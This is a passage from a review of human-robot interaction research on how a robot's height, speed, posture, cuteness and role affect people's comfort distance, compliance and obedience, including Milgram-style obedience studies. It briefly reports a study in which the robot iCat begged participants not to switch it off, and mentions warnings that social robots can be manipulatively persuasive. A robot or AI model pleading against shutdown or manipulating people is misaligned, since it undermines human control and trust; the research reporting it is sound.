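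Joosse and colleagues offer two explanations. People may forgive a robot for ignoring a social rule, as they forgive a small child. Or the noise of its motors may have warned participants that it was coming, whereas the assistants wore sneakers. The robot was also shorter than any of the assistants, which is one reason they varied height in their next experiment. They calculated that they needed 136 participants. An earlier analysis of the same data had led them to a different conclusion, which they now call premature.

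The next experiment used two plain wheeled robots, the 78-centimetre-tall Magabot and the 163-centimetre-tall Giraff, each with a pair of eyes on a screen. The 80 participants each stood on a marked spot while one of the robots drove up to them once, at up to 0.69 metres a second. They then filled in the Godspeed questionnaire. The researchers also varied how smoothly the robot accelerated and whether a recorded engine noise rose and fell with its speed. They predicted that the tall robot would seem more intelligent and the short one safer.

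People rated the short robot 3.69 for perceived safety on a five-point scale and the tall one 3.29. Perceived intelligence did not differ. This pattern matches what the fear view predicts, because the survey *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021) treats comfort, stress, fear and anxiety as closely related ideas.

The difference in safety is fragile, however. Joosse and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction and so reaches significance more easily. A two-tailed test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.064, which is not significant. The Magabot and the Giraff are also different models, and the researchers tested one in December 2012 and the other in June 2013, so any difference between the two groups of participants would look like an effect of height.

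The researchers checked whether the two samples were similar enough to combine, treating any difference of up to half a point as negligible. Every rating passed, including perceived safety. But one sample had met only the short robot and the other only the tall one, so this check already compared the two robots. The 0.40 difference they later report as an effect of height is within the margin they had treated as negligible.

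The result for intelligence is also weak evidence against the idea that height brings authority. The researchers estimate that they needed at least 184 people for a statistically powerful test, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also suggest that people may link height with intelligence only when a robot looks human, and neither robot in the experiment did. Nobody in the experiment had to take the robot's advice or do what it asked.

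The engine noise had a clearer effect than height. People found the robot more likeable and intelligent when the noise grew louder as the robot sped up and faded as it slowed down. Joosse and colleagues think people could tell from the fading noise that the robot was about to stop.

### Distances across experiments

Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) reviewed this literature in *How much distance do humans keep toward robots?* and combined the results of separate experiments in a meta-analysis. According to their data page, they had to estimate some values from published graphs and obtain others by email, so some of the original reports did not state the figures needed.

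The distances vary widely. Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann (2020), in *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, list an average of 57 centimetres from one of Walters' experiments and a range of 25 to 52 centimetres from another team, compared with 51 centimetres between two people. Oechsner and colleagues cite averages from 30 to 173 centimetres. A pooled average would mix people who walk up to a robot with people who wait for one to stop in front of them, and tiny robots with adult-sized ones.

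Lehmann and colleagues tested whether people leave proportionally less space around a small robot. They put NAO on a platform so that the top of its head was 20 centimetres below the top of the participant's, and asked 40 people to walk up and read the instructions on its chest. If people had scaled Hall's zones down to NAO's size, its personal zone would have run from 16 to 42 centimetres. Participants stopped at 48 centimetres on average, just inside the personal zone for a human being. Each person kept a similar distance across three visits, and distances varied more than twice as much between people as between one person's visits.

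Participants may have responded to the robot's face at eye level and ignored the size of its body, or the size of the lettering on its chest, which they had come to read, could have determined where they stood. People also keep a similar distance from NAO when it is on the floor. Lehmann and colleagues report that in *Stop! That is Close Enough* (Obaid, Sandoval and colleagues, 2016), people who approached NAO on the ground left about 50 centimetres when it stood and 35 when it sat. Sitting makes NAO both lower and less ready to move, so the 15-centimetre difference could reflect its height or its apparent intentions.

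### Speed, direction, gaze and experience

If people fear a collision, a robot's movement should matter at least as much as its size, because a fast robot leaves less time to react. Butler and Agah's participants preferred approaches at 0.25 and 0.4 metres a second to one at 1.0, although people walk at about 1.3. But very slow robots can annoy people. When Dautenhahn and colleagues had a robot slow from 0.4 to 0.25 metres a second as it came near, 60 per cent of participants found the final speed about right and the rest found it too slow.

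Speed and distance partly compensate for each other. Oechsner and colleagues describe an experiment by Neggers and colleagues in which a robot passed people at four speeds and four distances. At 60 centimetres, the closest distance, people were most comfortable with the slowest speed, 0.35 metres a second, but at 80 centimetres and beyond they preferred 0.8. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) argues that distance alone is too simple a measure, because pedestrians' comfort near e-scooters also depends on how soon the two would collide if neither changed course. The paper predicts a similar but weaker effect for robots.

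Haney, Ammons and Choi, who found little effect of size with virtual robot arms, compared height and speed in another simulation. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, 56 people loaded boxes onto a robotic cart in a virtual warehouse. The cart was 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres tall and moved at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres a second, along a straight aisle or a curved route around the end of a shelf.

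Height had no effect on fear or trust. The tallest cart did raise mental workload, to 45 out of 100 compared with 37 for the middle-height cart, perhaps because people had to lift boxes higher. Speed mattered only on the curved route, where the fastest cart scored 1.29 for fear on a six-point scale, compared with 1.05 on the straight route. Even the highest score was close to no fear. The cart's height may not have alarmed anyone because the cart drove to a shared loading point instead of straight at the person.

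Knowing that nothing can hit them does not always reassure people in virtual reality. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), ten people encountered large driverless factory vehicles both in person and in virtual reality, and felt slightly less safe in virtual reality. Three of them said so even though they knew that they were in no danger there. Participants were most bothered by how late the vehicle began to swerve and how little room it left at the side.

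Other experiments give conflicting results on speed. Haney and colleagues cite one in which slower approaches increased trust and another in which people let slower robots come closer, but also several that found no effect on comfort or distance. The studies that found no effect seem to include *'Hey robot, please step back!'*, by Lauckner, Kobiela and Manzey, who were developing a transport robot for hospital corridors. Haney and colleagues suggest that predictability may matter more than speed. This would fit with Joosse's study, in which engine noise helped people because they could hear what the robot was about to do.

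The side on which a robot passes also affects people's comfort. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* reports two studies in which a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot passed people on different sides and at different distances. People were more comfortable when the robot passed farther away, but at the same distance they were less comfortable when it passed behind them than in front. People cannot watch a robot behind them, which again suggests that vigilance is a cause. Oechsner and colleagues also report that raising a robot's speed from 0.5 to 1 metre a second increased stress, particularly when it approached from the side.

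Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, used the PR2 to study how gaze and experience with robots affect the distance people keep. Participants approached the robot and also let it approach them. According to Joosse and colleagues, participants kept further away when the robot met their gaze than when it looked elsewhere, and people familiar with robots stood closer than newcomers. The robot was the same size throughout. People also keep further back from a person who looks at them, so the effect of gaze suggests that distance has a social side that fear of collision alone would not explain.

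Stress from sources other than the robot's size can also increase the distance people keep. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022), in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, had a mobile manufacturing robot approach 72 people in corridors of different sizes, sometimes while they were doing a second mental task. Neither the corridor nor the task directly changed comfort distance. But people felt more aroused and less in control in small corridors and when doing the second task, and those feelings were associated with larger distances. Distances shrank as participants gained experience with the robot.

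### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Most of the robots above roll on wheels, and few are as tall as an adult. In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) used Ameca, a humanoid 187 centimetres tall with silicone skin on its face and hands. It stood still and chatted about hobbies, travel and films, using lines written by a language model. Nineteen people sat on a high chair facing it for three minutes each at 2, 1.5, 1 and then 0.5 metres, and rated their comfort out of 10.

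Average comfort was 8.32 at 2 metres and 7.64 at half a metre. Distance had a significant effect overall, but no two distances differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone also experienced the distances in the same order, so boredom with the conversation could explain the fall as well as closeness could. If size alone made people keep their distance, a robot taller than most men should have alarmed them more at half a metre than it did. But the high chair reduced the difference in height, and people have less reason to worry about a collision with a robot that cannot walk.

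The researchers also trained software to judge from recordings of participants' eyes whether they felt comfortable. A simple set of yes-or-no rules was right 67 per cent of the time, better than more complex models, and relied most on the pupil's minimum size. Pupils respond to mental effort as well as to alarm, so this method does not detect fear specifically.

A humanoid's outline also changes as it walks. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a Booster T1, which is 1.18 metres tall, walk towards 41 seated people at 0.4 metres a second. It started 3.5 metres away with its arms in one of four positions, and participants clicked a mouse when it was as close as they found comfortable. The researchers ran the test in two rooms, 2.5 and 5 metres wide.

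| Arm position | Reach in front of torso | Stopping distance, narrow room | Stopping distance, wide room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm |
| Partly extended | 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm |

People stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres further away when its arms pointed straight at them than when its arms were down. Part of this apparent effect of bulk is geometric, because Gao and colleagues measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the participant's chair, and the arms reached 45 centimetres forward. The stopping distance rose by less than that, so participants let the robot's hands come nearer than they had let its torso come with its arms down. The researchers caution against reading the increase as purely psychological.

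The ratings are better evidence of unease. On a seven-point comfort scale combining items on safety, intimidation, intrusion, predictability and confinement, the robot scored about 4.1 in the narrow room with its arms down and 3.0 with them straight out. Participants may have disliked the outstretched arms without needing the hands to stay as far away as the torso had. The narrow room also made people slightly less comfortable and widened their pupils, but it did not change where they stopped the robot. Comfort distance can miss unease that people report or show in other ways.

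People also differed more than the averages show. To stay outside the limits set by four out of five participants, the robot would have had to stop 88 centimetres away with its arms down and 147 centimetres away with them straight out. The T1 is shorter than the middle robot in Hiroi and Ito's experiment and about level with a seated adult's eyes, so these distances are better evidence about the effect of posture than of height.

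People who explain their fear of humanoids tend to talk about what the machine might do. In *Robots in the City* (2026), researchers asked 25 people how safe streets would feel with different robots on them, and 15 explained their answers, in Korean. One man in his thirties had seen on YouTube how violently a humanoid moves when it falls. A man in his twenties thought a delivery robot was unlikely to hurt anyone, but worried that a humanoid might malfunction. He would not feel safe meeting one in the middle of the night. A woman in her thirties felt uneasy because she could not tell what the humanoid was there for, a worry that a smaller body would not remove.

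## The view that small, friendly robots get more compliance

If people feel uneasy around a large robot, they may be less willing to do what it asks. On this view, people comply with a robot because they like it or feel at ease with it, so a small robot gets more compliance than an imposing one. The authority view predicts the opposite.

Researchers offer several reasons why a small robot might get more compliance. People may like it and want to please it, or see it as vulnerable, like a child, and want to look after it. They may also feel less discomfort near it and so have less reason to end the encounter, which could increase compliance even if they don't grow fond of it.

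### A table that asks a favour

Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested the effect of height on a robot with no humanlike features, a mobile service table built from stacked modules. The short version was 95 centimetres tall. An extra module made the tall version 132 centimetres without changing its colour, shape or material.

The 44 participants were students, with 22 assigned to each version. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, agreeableness and negative attitudes towards robots. Each student sat in an armchair and spent about ten minutes on a simple computer task. The researcher then said the experiment was over and left to fetch the approval for the student's course credit. While the student waited, the table drove in, steered by a hidden operator, and stopped 110 centimetres away. It did not speak. A tablet on top displayed an invitation to volunteer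 for a 300-question questionnaire, with a chance to stop after every 25 questions. When the student picked up the tablet, the table backed away a little and waited.

Seventeen of the 22 students who met the short table picked up the tablet, and 15 of the 22 who met the tall one did, a difference that was not significant. But students answered 132.9 questions on average for the short table and 80.6 for the tall one. They also reported less discomfort with the short table (1.87 against 2.74 on the nine-point RoSAS scale). Ratings of warmth (3.64 and 3.73) and competence (5.37 and 5.55) did not differ significantly.

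The statistical evidence is marginal. Faber and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for both the number of answers and discomfort, but the test statistics, F(1, 40) = 4.00 for answers and 3.9 for discomfort, are slightly below the 4.08 or so needed to meet the conventional threshold. Both tests also adjust for the students' own height and age. The groups were so small that four students who answered all 300 questions instead of none could produce the whole gap in answers, since each would raise a group's average by nearly 14.

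The result also conflicts with the telepresence experiment, in which a team leader had less influence when shown on a low screen. The two cases differ, though, because the leader had authority to lose and a robotic table asking for a favour has none.

### Comfort or convenience

A tall table might get fewer answers because it is awkward to use. One student called it "too tall and wide" and could not see what people would do with it. Before building the robot, Faber and colleagues tested cardboard mock-ups to make sure seated people could easily reach the equipment at both heights.

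The results also suggest that inconvenience was not the main cause. If the tall table had been hard to reach or read, many fewer students should have picked up the tablet. Once they were holding it, the table's height made no difference to the effort of answering another page. The averages cover all 44 students, including those who never picked up the tablet, so those who did answered roughly 172 questions for the short table and 118 for the tall one. On these figures, about three quarters of the gap came from how long students kept answering.

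Discomfort could explain why they stopped sooner, since someone uneasy near a waiting robot has a reason to finish and send it away. But students rated their discomfort after answering the questions, and Faber and colleagues do not report testing whether it explained the difference in answers.

The evidence that students liked the short table more is mixed. In interviews, 14 of 22 described it positively, compared with 8 of 22 for the tall one, and words such as "cute" came up for it, but students did not rate it as warmer. Faber and colleagues suggest that the short table may have seemed vulnerable or childlike, but acknowledge that none of their results indicate this.

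### Pepper as a peer and as an authority

In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) gave the same robot, the wheeled humanoid Pepper, two different roles in a study of 32 people. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, it called them in when they knocked and ran the session with nobody else in the room. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper.

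In the University of Toronto study *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, participants did attention and memory tasks hard enough to make advice welcome. They answered, heard a suggestion from the robot Pepper and then gave a final answer. Each person did three tasks twice, once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with it imposing financial penalties for wrong ones.

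The researchers had expected Pepper to be more persuasive as an authority than as a peer, but found the opposite. Popular Science puts its success rate as a peer at around 60 per cent with both men and women, and as an authority at around 25 per cent with men and 45 per cent with women. Pepper still had some influence as an authority, since most people in that group changed some answers by the end. It was also more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it imposed penalties.

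Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may have rejected the robot as a legitimate authority, found its behaviour domineering or felt that it threatened their autonomy. The last two explanations fit the view that people resist an imposing robot. However, the groups differed in more than Pepper's title, because only the peer group met a human experimenter, who introduced the robot. Saunderson recalls that most people in the authority group were visibly uncomfortable at first, and he thinks this was because they weren't used to having a robot in charge. The gap between men and women is also based on a small sample, with only 16 people in each group.

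The NESS (2021), a sceptics' website, suggests that Pepper's cuteness may also have kept people from accepting it as an authority, and proposes repeating the experiment with other robot designs and with a human in Pepper's place. If that is right, Pepper's small, friendly body did not suit a commanding role, and a more imposing robot might have lost less influence. Saunderson and Nejat could not test this because they used only one robot.

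### Cuteness and the wish to help

The idea that small bodies invite help draws on the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's "baby schema", a set of infant features such as a large head, big eyes and short limbs that prompt adults to give care. In *The 'Aww' Factor*, Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026) tested whether the schema extends to robots, using photographs of 251 robots. One group of 156 people rated how cute each robot was, and another 152 rated how much they would like to take care of it and how likely they would be to help or protect it. Cuter robots tended to score higher for care, with a correlation of 0.77. Robots that looked younger seemed cuter, but resemblance to a human made no difference.

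These are ratings of photographs, and Perugia and colleagues found only one earlier study that examined caretaking behaviour directly. In that study, Feng and colleagues filmed people with five robotic plush toys and saw more caregiving when the toys had a childlike shape and voice. The toys varied in shape and voice, not height, so a small body without childlike features might not have the same effect.

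A robot's manner can also make people reluctant to act against it. *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* describes an experiment with iCat, a robot that can mimic human facial expressions. The experimenter told adults to switch it off, which would supposedly erase its memory and personality, and the robot begged them not to. People hesitated longer when the robot had been agreeable, but also when it had seemed intelligent, so its agreeableness may not fully explain their reluctance.

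People may also help a small robot for fun. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024) studied street robots that ask passers-by for help. Six participants expected helping to be entertaining, and one thought a little robot wobbling along the road was cute enough without extra design.

*Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2018) tested more directly whether people comply with a robot because they like it. Seventy-two people played a game in which they made a drink for an alien in ten steps. At each step they could choose for themselves or pay extra for a robot's advice. The robot, SociBot, had a projected face with either upturned or downturned eyebrows and lips. Participants asked the upturned face for advice 5.31 times on average and the downturned one 4.25 times. They also felt less anger towards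 the upturned face, although both versions gave advice in forceful terms such as "you are obliged to".

How much people liked the robot fully accounted for the effect of its face on how trustworthy they said it was and how much they resented its advice. But people who said they trusted the robot more did not ask for significantly more advice (the correlation was only 0.15), so liking explains what people said about the robot better than how they acted.

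Other research suggests that cuteness helps only with some requests. Perugia and colleagues cite experiments in which cute service robots made people more willing to interact for entertainment or friendly conversation, but not for financial advice or car repairs. They also cite a study in which cuteness raised people's initial interest in a robot but did not lead them to accept it. Built In's *Why Are Robots So Freaking Cute?* mentions eldercare research in which people were less receptive to suggestions from cute robots.

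### The size people want in a companion

People often give reasons that fit this view when they talk about robots for the home. Oh and Ju (2020), in *Age-Related Differences in Fixation Pattern on a Companion Robot*, showed 62 adults a motionless model of a bear-like robot 44 centimetres tall and asked about its size. Of the 31 older adults (aged 55 to 76), 17 thought the size was right, seven wanted it smaller and seven wanted it larger. Most of the 17 said a bigger robot would scare them, and one feared it might be "beyond my control". Another compared small robots to babies, which are cute because they are tiny.

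Those who wanted a larger robot mostly had practical reasons. They did not want to bend down to talk to it or read its screen, and some younger adults worried that people would treat a very small robot as a toy. Of the 31 younger adults, 10 were content with the robot's size, 10 wanted it larger and 11 wanted it smaller. Oh and Ju cite earlier studies in which older people preferred robots about the size of NAO to human-sized ones. But the participants had only looked at the bear, so their answers show what size they would welcome at home, not whether they would take its advice.

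Some evidence also comes from a four-week workplace trial by University of Cambridge researchers. According to HealthExec, 26 employees of a technology company attended weekly wellbeing sessions with either QTrobot, a humanoid about 90 centimetres tall, or Misty, a small toylike robot. Both robots had the same script, voice and facial expressions, but Misty did more for the employees' mental health, according to The Medical Republic's *Looks make a difference, even for robots*. Misty is smaller but also less humanlike, and HealthExec attributes the difference in results to the uncanny valley.

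### Deference that people do not notice

If people comply with small robots because they seem harmless, they may be trusting the robots for a bad reason. A harmless look is little evidence of whether a robot's advice is accurate or what it does with the information it collects. Lacey and Caudwell argue in *Super cute home robots are coming* (The Conversation) that cute home robots seem to need protection, which makes people forget how much personal data the robots can reach. Young (2021) warns in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you* that humanlike social robots can be "dangerously persuasive".

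A cute look can also change what people expect a machine to do. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, showed 346 Chinese students a picture of an AI avatar that had to decide whether to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five. Students put the chance that it would divert the trolley at 63 per cent for a cute avatar and 72 per cent for a less cute one. They did not think the cute avatar was more competent, and they may have expected it to be passive rather than kind.

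People may rate a cute robot too leniently, and a robot that learns from their ratings may then keep failing. In a pilot study, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a plush toy and pressed a key to mark its performance good or bad. A tablet on the robot showed either a cute face, with large eyes set low, or a less cute one, with small eyes set high. Participants saw two successes and two failures with each face. They gave the cute face 2.65 positive marks for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the other. The one-tailed p-value was 0.061, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.12, so the difference could easily be chance.

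People may be less likely to notice a small, friendly robot's influence than an imposing one's. A robot that gives orders can make people feel angry or pushed around, which may lead them to question the order, while a friendly robot does not provoke these reactions. Faber's experiment does not show that a small robot's influence is harder to notice. Students gave the same kinds of reasons for complying whether the table was small or tall, citing their own helpfulness or curiosity rather than the robot. The experiment also does not show overtrust, since the table asked for a favour and gave no advice that could be wrong. The same readiness to help would be riskier if a small delivery robot asked someone to let it into a locked building.

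A friendly manner seems to do less to preserve trust in a robot once people see it make mistakes. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that in an experiment at Drexel University, Pepper's errors reduced trust and reliance whether or not it used social gestures, and may have reduced them more when it did. Ghazali's participants did not learn which choices were right until the game ended, so they had little besides the robot's face and manner to help them judge its advice.

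## The view that role and behaviour matter more than the body

Some researchers think that people respond mainly to a robot's role, its behaviour and the situation in which they meet it, and that its size and shape add little. On this view, a person who keeps working because a robot in a laboratory tells them to is deferring to the university that put it in charge, and would do much the same for a robot with a different body.

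If this view is right, people's behaviour should change when the same robot is given a new role or manner, and stay much the same when a different robot is given the same role. In the experiment with Pepper, people followed the robot's suggestions more often when it was a peer than when it ran the session, which supports the prediction about roles. Most of the evidence about bodies comes from obedience experiments.

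These experiments are modelled on a series that the American psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man in the next room stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrong. The shocks were fake, and the man was working with Milgram. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter went through four prompts, starting with a polite request and ending with an order.

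Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, note that Milgram tried 24 versions of his obedience experiment, and that a clear majority of volunteers gave every shock in only some of them. They also cite Künstler's analysis of these versions, which found that an average of 11 per cent went on to the end where they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with 55 per cent where stopping meant a direct clash. Much of this obedience may therefore have been reluctance to be rude to someone's face, which people may not feel in the same way towards a robot.

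### Renaming files for a robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) at the University of Manitoba replaced the shocks with the tedious task of changing the extensions of image files from "jpg" to "png". The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants weren't told how many batches there were. The experimenter was a 27-year-old man for some participants and NAO, a 58-centimetre robot sitting upright on a desk, for others. Both were called Jim, according to the magazine Discover.

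A hidden operator in the next room controlled the robot. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers told participants that the robot needed "thinking time", which it signalled with a blinking light on its chest. These pauses gave the operator time to respond. The researchers also said that the engineering department wanted to test the robot's advanced artificial intelligence, and they told participants twice that they could quit at any time. When someone tried to stop, Jim urged them to continue with prompts modelled on Milgram's. The session ended when a participant had objected five times or worked for 80 minutes.

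Eighty-six per cent of participants kept going for the full 80 minutes under the man, who wore a lab coat, compared with 46 per cent under the robot. The percentages match 12 people out of 14 and 6 out of 13, so the groups were small.

Nearly half the participants stayed for a robot that looks like a small child. Its body was not imposing, so its role in the session more likely explains why they stayed. But the man had the same role and was obeyed nearly twice as often, so role was not the only factor.

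Cormier and colleagues suspect that some participants treated the people behind the robot as the real authority. *Can robots be managers, too?* (Young and Cormier, 2014) reports that others assumed the robot was malfunctioning because its request was so odd, but carried on anyway. Those participants obeyed the robot without trusting it. If a robot's position can produce that kind of obedience, people may follow a robot they believe is faulty, whatever its body looks like.

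### The same job in different bodies

In *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015) of the Manitoba group then gave the same experimenter's role to NAO, to a disc-shaped robot like the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and to a machine resembling a computer server that communicated only through sounds and lights. They also varied whether the robot seemed autonomous or remote-controlled. Of 32 participants, 44 per cent obeyed to the end.

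Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, compared these robots with a human experimenter. They found that 86 per cent of participants obeyed the person, 50 per cent the server, 46 per cent NAO and 38 per cent the disc. The figures for the person and NAO match those of 2013, so they probably come from the same sessions. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or its apparent autonomy on obedience. They suggest that obedience depends more on how much authority people think the robot has. That link is a correlation, and it may run the other way, since people who have just obeyed a robot for 80 minutes may conclude that it had authority.

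Groups this small can't show that the body makes no difference. Thirty-two people spread over these set-ups makes about eight in each, so 38 and 50 per cent would be three and four people out of eight. When three people out of eight obey, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 76 per cent, so one body could have produced twice as much obedience as another without the researchers detecting it. The result does show that a robot without a face or arms can keep some people at a tedious job. It is weak evidence about the effect of height, since the robots differed in shape and in much else.

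### Robot coaches of different sizes

Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested the effect of the body with more people. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles, a task that takes hundreds of attempts to master. A coach called Alex told them how many they had found, and they could press a button to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they pressed it, Alex urged them to keep practising, at first with a polite request and finally by claiming that more practice was "absolutely essential". The fifth press ended the session, and there was no test. The researchers used the time between the first and fifth presses as a measure of compliance, but it is closer to obedience, because people had already asked to stop.

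In the first study, 60 civilians each had one of three coaches: a person, a NAO robot, or a Roomba with a plastic shell and a camera. The coach was either in the room or on live video, making six groups of ten. Both robots ran without a hidden operator and spoke in the same synthetic voice. On a 100-point scale of human likeness, which counts features such as a face and arms, NAO scored 46 and the Roomba scored less than 1.

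The civilians kept going for about as long with the Roomba as with NAO, and Haring and colleagues wondered whether both were too small and cute to carry authority. They repeated the experiment with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet (1.83 metres) tall.

| Coach | Human likeness (0 to 100) | Extra practice, civilians | Extra practice, cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
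| Person | – | 21.5 min | 27.6 min |
| NAO | 46 | 9.6 min | 8.8 min |
| Modified Roomba | under 1 | 9.8 min | 11.4 min |
| Baxter | 27 | not tested | 7.8 min |

The cadets practised for the shortest time with Baxter, although the differences among the three robots were not significant. With 20 to 27 cadets per coach, this null result is more informative than the one from Manitoba. The averages and standard errors suggest that Baxter could have kept cadets practising three minutes longer than NAO, but hardly more. The human coach kept them practising 19 minutes longer. Baxter's body, more than three times as tall as NAO's, therefore added little or no authority in this setting.

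Baxter differs from NAO in more than height. It looks more mechanical, and the cadets it coached were spending less time on each image than NAO's group even before they first asked to stop. Haring and colleagues also kept every coach's movements small, so the cadets saw how big Baxter was without seeing what it could do.

Having the coach in the room mattered somewhat more than its shape. Civilians continued for an average of 15.6 minutes with a coach beside them and 11.7 minutes with one on video. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand, and then barely (p = 0.047).

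The cadets were trained to follow orders, but they were no more obedient to the robots than the civilians were. They averaged a little over nine minutes across the robots, and the civilians just under ten. This is some evidence against the idea that people respond to position alone, because a military academy teaches its members to do that. Haring and colleagues suggest that participants may never have accepted the robots' authority. Several complained afterwards that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn, and the researchers think that people may forgive an unhelpful person more readily than an unhelpful machine. If so, the robots lost authority through their behaviour, which supports the view that behaviour matters.

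No participants practised without a coach, so the roughly ten minutes of extra work can't all be counted as obedience. The computer also showed participants made-up scores just above the pass mark, which gave them their own reason to continue.

### Electric shocks and a robot supervisor

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a version of Milgram's shock experiment in which 20 people took orders from a professor and 20 from a humanoid robot. The procedure stopped at the tenth button, supposedly 150 volts, a limit now usual for ethical reasons. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

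The identical rates show that a robot can fill the experimenter's role well enough for the procedure to work, but they are weaker evidence that people obey robots as readily as professors. When Grzyb and Dolinski later ran the same kind of procedure with a human experimenter, 36 out of 40 people went to the end, again 90 per cent. Almost everyone obeys in this procedure, perhaps because each shock is only slightly stronger than the one before, so it is poorly suited to detecting differences between authorities. With 20 people in each group, the robot's true rate could have been nearly 20 percentage points lower than the professor's without the experiment detecting it. Grzyb and colleagues also used only one robot, so their result concerns the role and not the robot's size or shape.

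Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) had either a human instructor on video chat or a computer-animated character with no physical body tell people to perform up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45 per cent of participants completed all 18, whichever instructor they had, and the two groups reported similar stress and shame.

In a tedious task, where fewer people obey to the end, participants again obeyed a person more often than a robot. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the file-renaming experiment in Poland with either Pepper or a person as the experimenter. The experimenter urged on anyone who paused for more than ten seconds. Sixty-three per cent of participants obeyed the robot and 75 per cent obeyed the person. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work,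 participants renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the person, taking an average of 82 and 23 seconds per file. A few participants who almost stopped working probably inflated the 82-second average, since renaming 224 files at that pace would take about five hours.

Participants could therefore stay until the end with the robot while doing less of what it asked. Recording only whether they stayed would have missed most of the difference. Robot supervision does not always have this effect, since people in Haring's experiments worked as accurately under the robots as under the person.

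Obedience was 46 per cent with NAO in Manitoba and 63 per cent with Pepper, which is twice as tall, in Poland. Comparing these results cannot isolate the effect of the robot's body, because the experiments took place in different countries more than ten years apart. Obedience to the human experimenter also differed, at 86 per cent in Manitoba and 75 per cent in Poland.

### Robots that ask people to move

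In the laboratory, the robot's role was to run a session, which gave it a much stronger claim to obedience than a cleaning robot has when it needs someone to step aside. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) reports two online studies of what people said they would do if a robot needed them to move out of its way. In one, 61 people imagined putting luggage into a locker at a railway station. In the other, 93 imagined getting their kitchen ready for a party.

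Participants first watched short videos of the robots driving towards the camera and saw a sketch of each beside a man 1.8 metres tall. At the station, the robots were a large industrial cleaning machine, Pepper and a Roomba. In the kitchen, TIAGo, a humanoid service robot, replaced the cleaning machine. Babel and colleagues wrote 15 approaches for each setting, including thanks, jokes, commands and threats. Each participant read five descriptions of what the robot said or did and stated for each whether they would move at once, move, finish their own task first or refuse.

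The robots' bodies clearly affected people's impressions. People found the industrial cleaning machine as authoritative as a human cleaner, and more authoritative than Pepper or the Roomba. In the kitchen, they found TIAGo the most authoritative of the robots and the Roomba the least. But Babel and colleagues could not build a valid model to predict people's intentions from the robots' characteristics.

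The robot's manner made a large difference. At the station, 86 per cent said they would move without finishing their task when the robot promised to thank them aloud in front of other passengers. Only 41 per cent said so when it told them to get out of the way and grew louder until others noticed. In the kitchen, about a third refused outright when the robot gave a command or threatened to go on strike. Nine people wrote that they would switch the robot off if it behaved like this.

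The setting also seemed to matter. People who felt the robot had more power than they did were more willing to move at the station and less willing in the kitchen. Babel and colleagues attribute this to the robot's role. In a station, a passenger is a guest and the robot represents the cleaning company, whereas at home the robot is a servant and its owner expects to be in charge. The explanation is sensible, but the two studies also differed in wording, in one of the robots and in the participants, whose average age was 24 in the station study and 38 in the kitchen study.

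Size did matter when the robot used its body to make the request. When the robot drove up to them or nudged their luggage, people at the station accepted the request more readily from the Roomba than from the larger robots. This fits the view that large machines alarm people, and suggests that a robot's body may matter little while the robot is talking but more once it moves towards someone. However, people were stating their intentions after watching videos a few seconds long, not responding to a robot in front of them.

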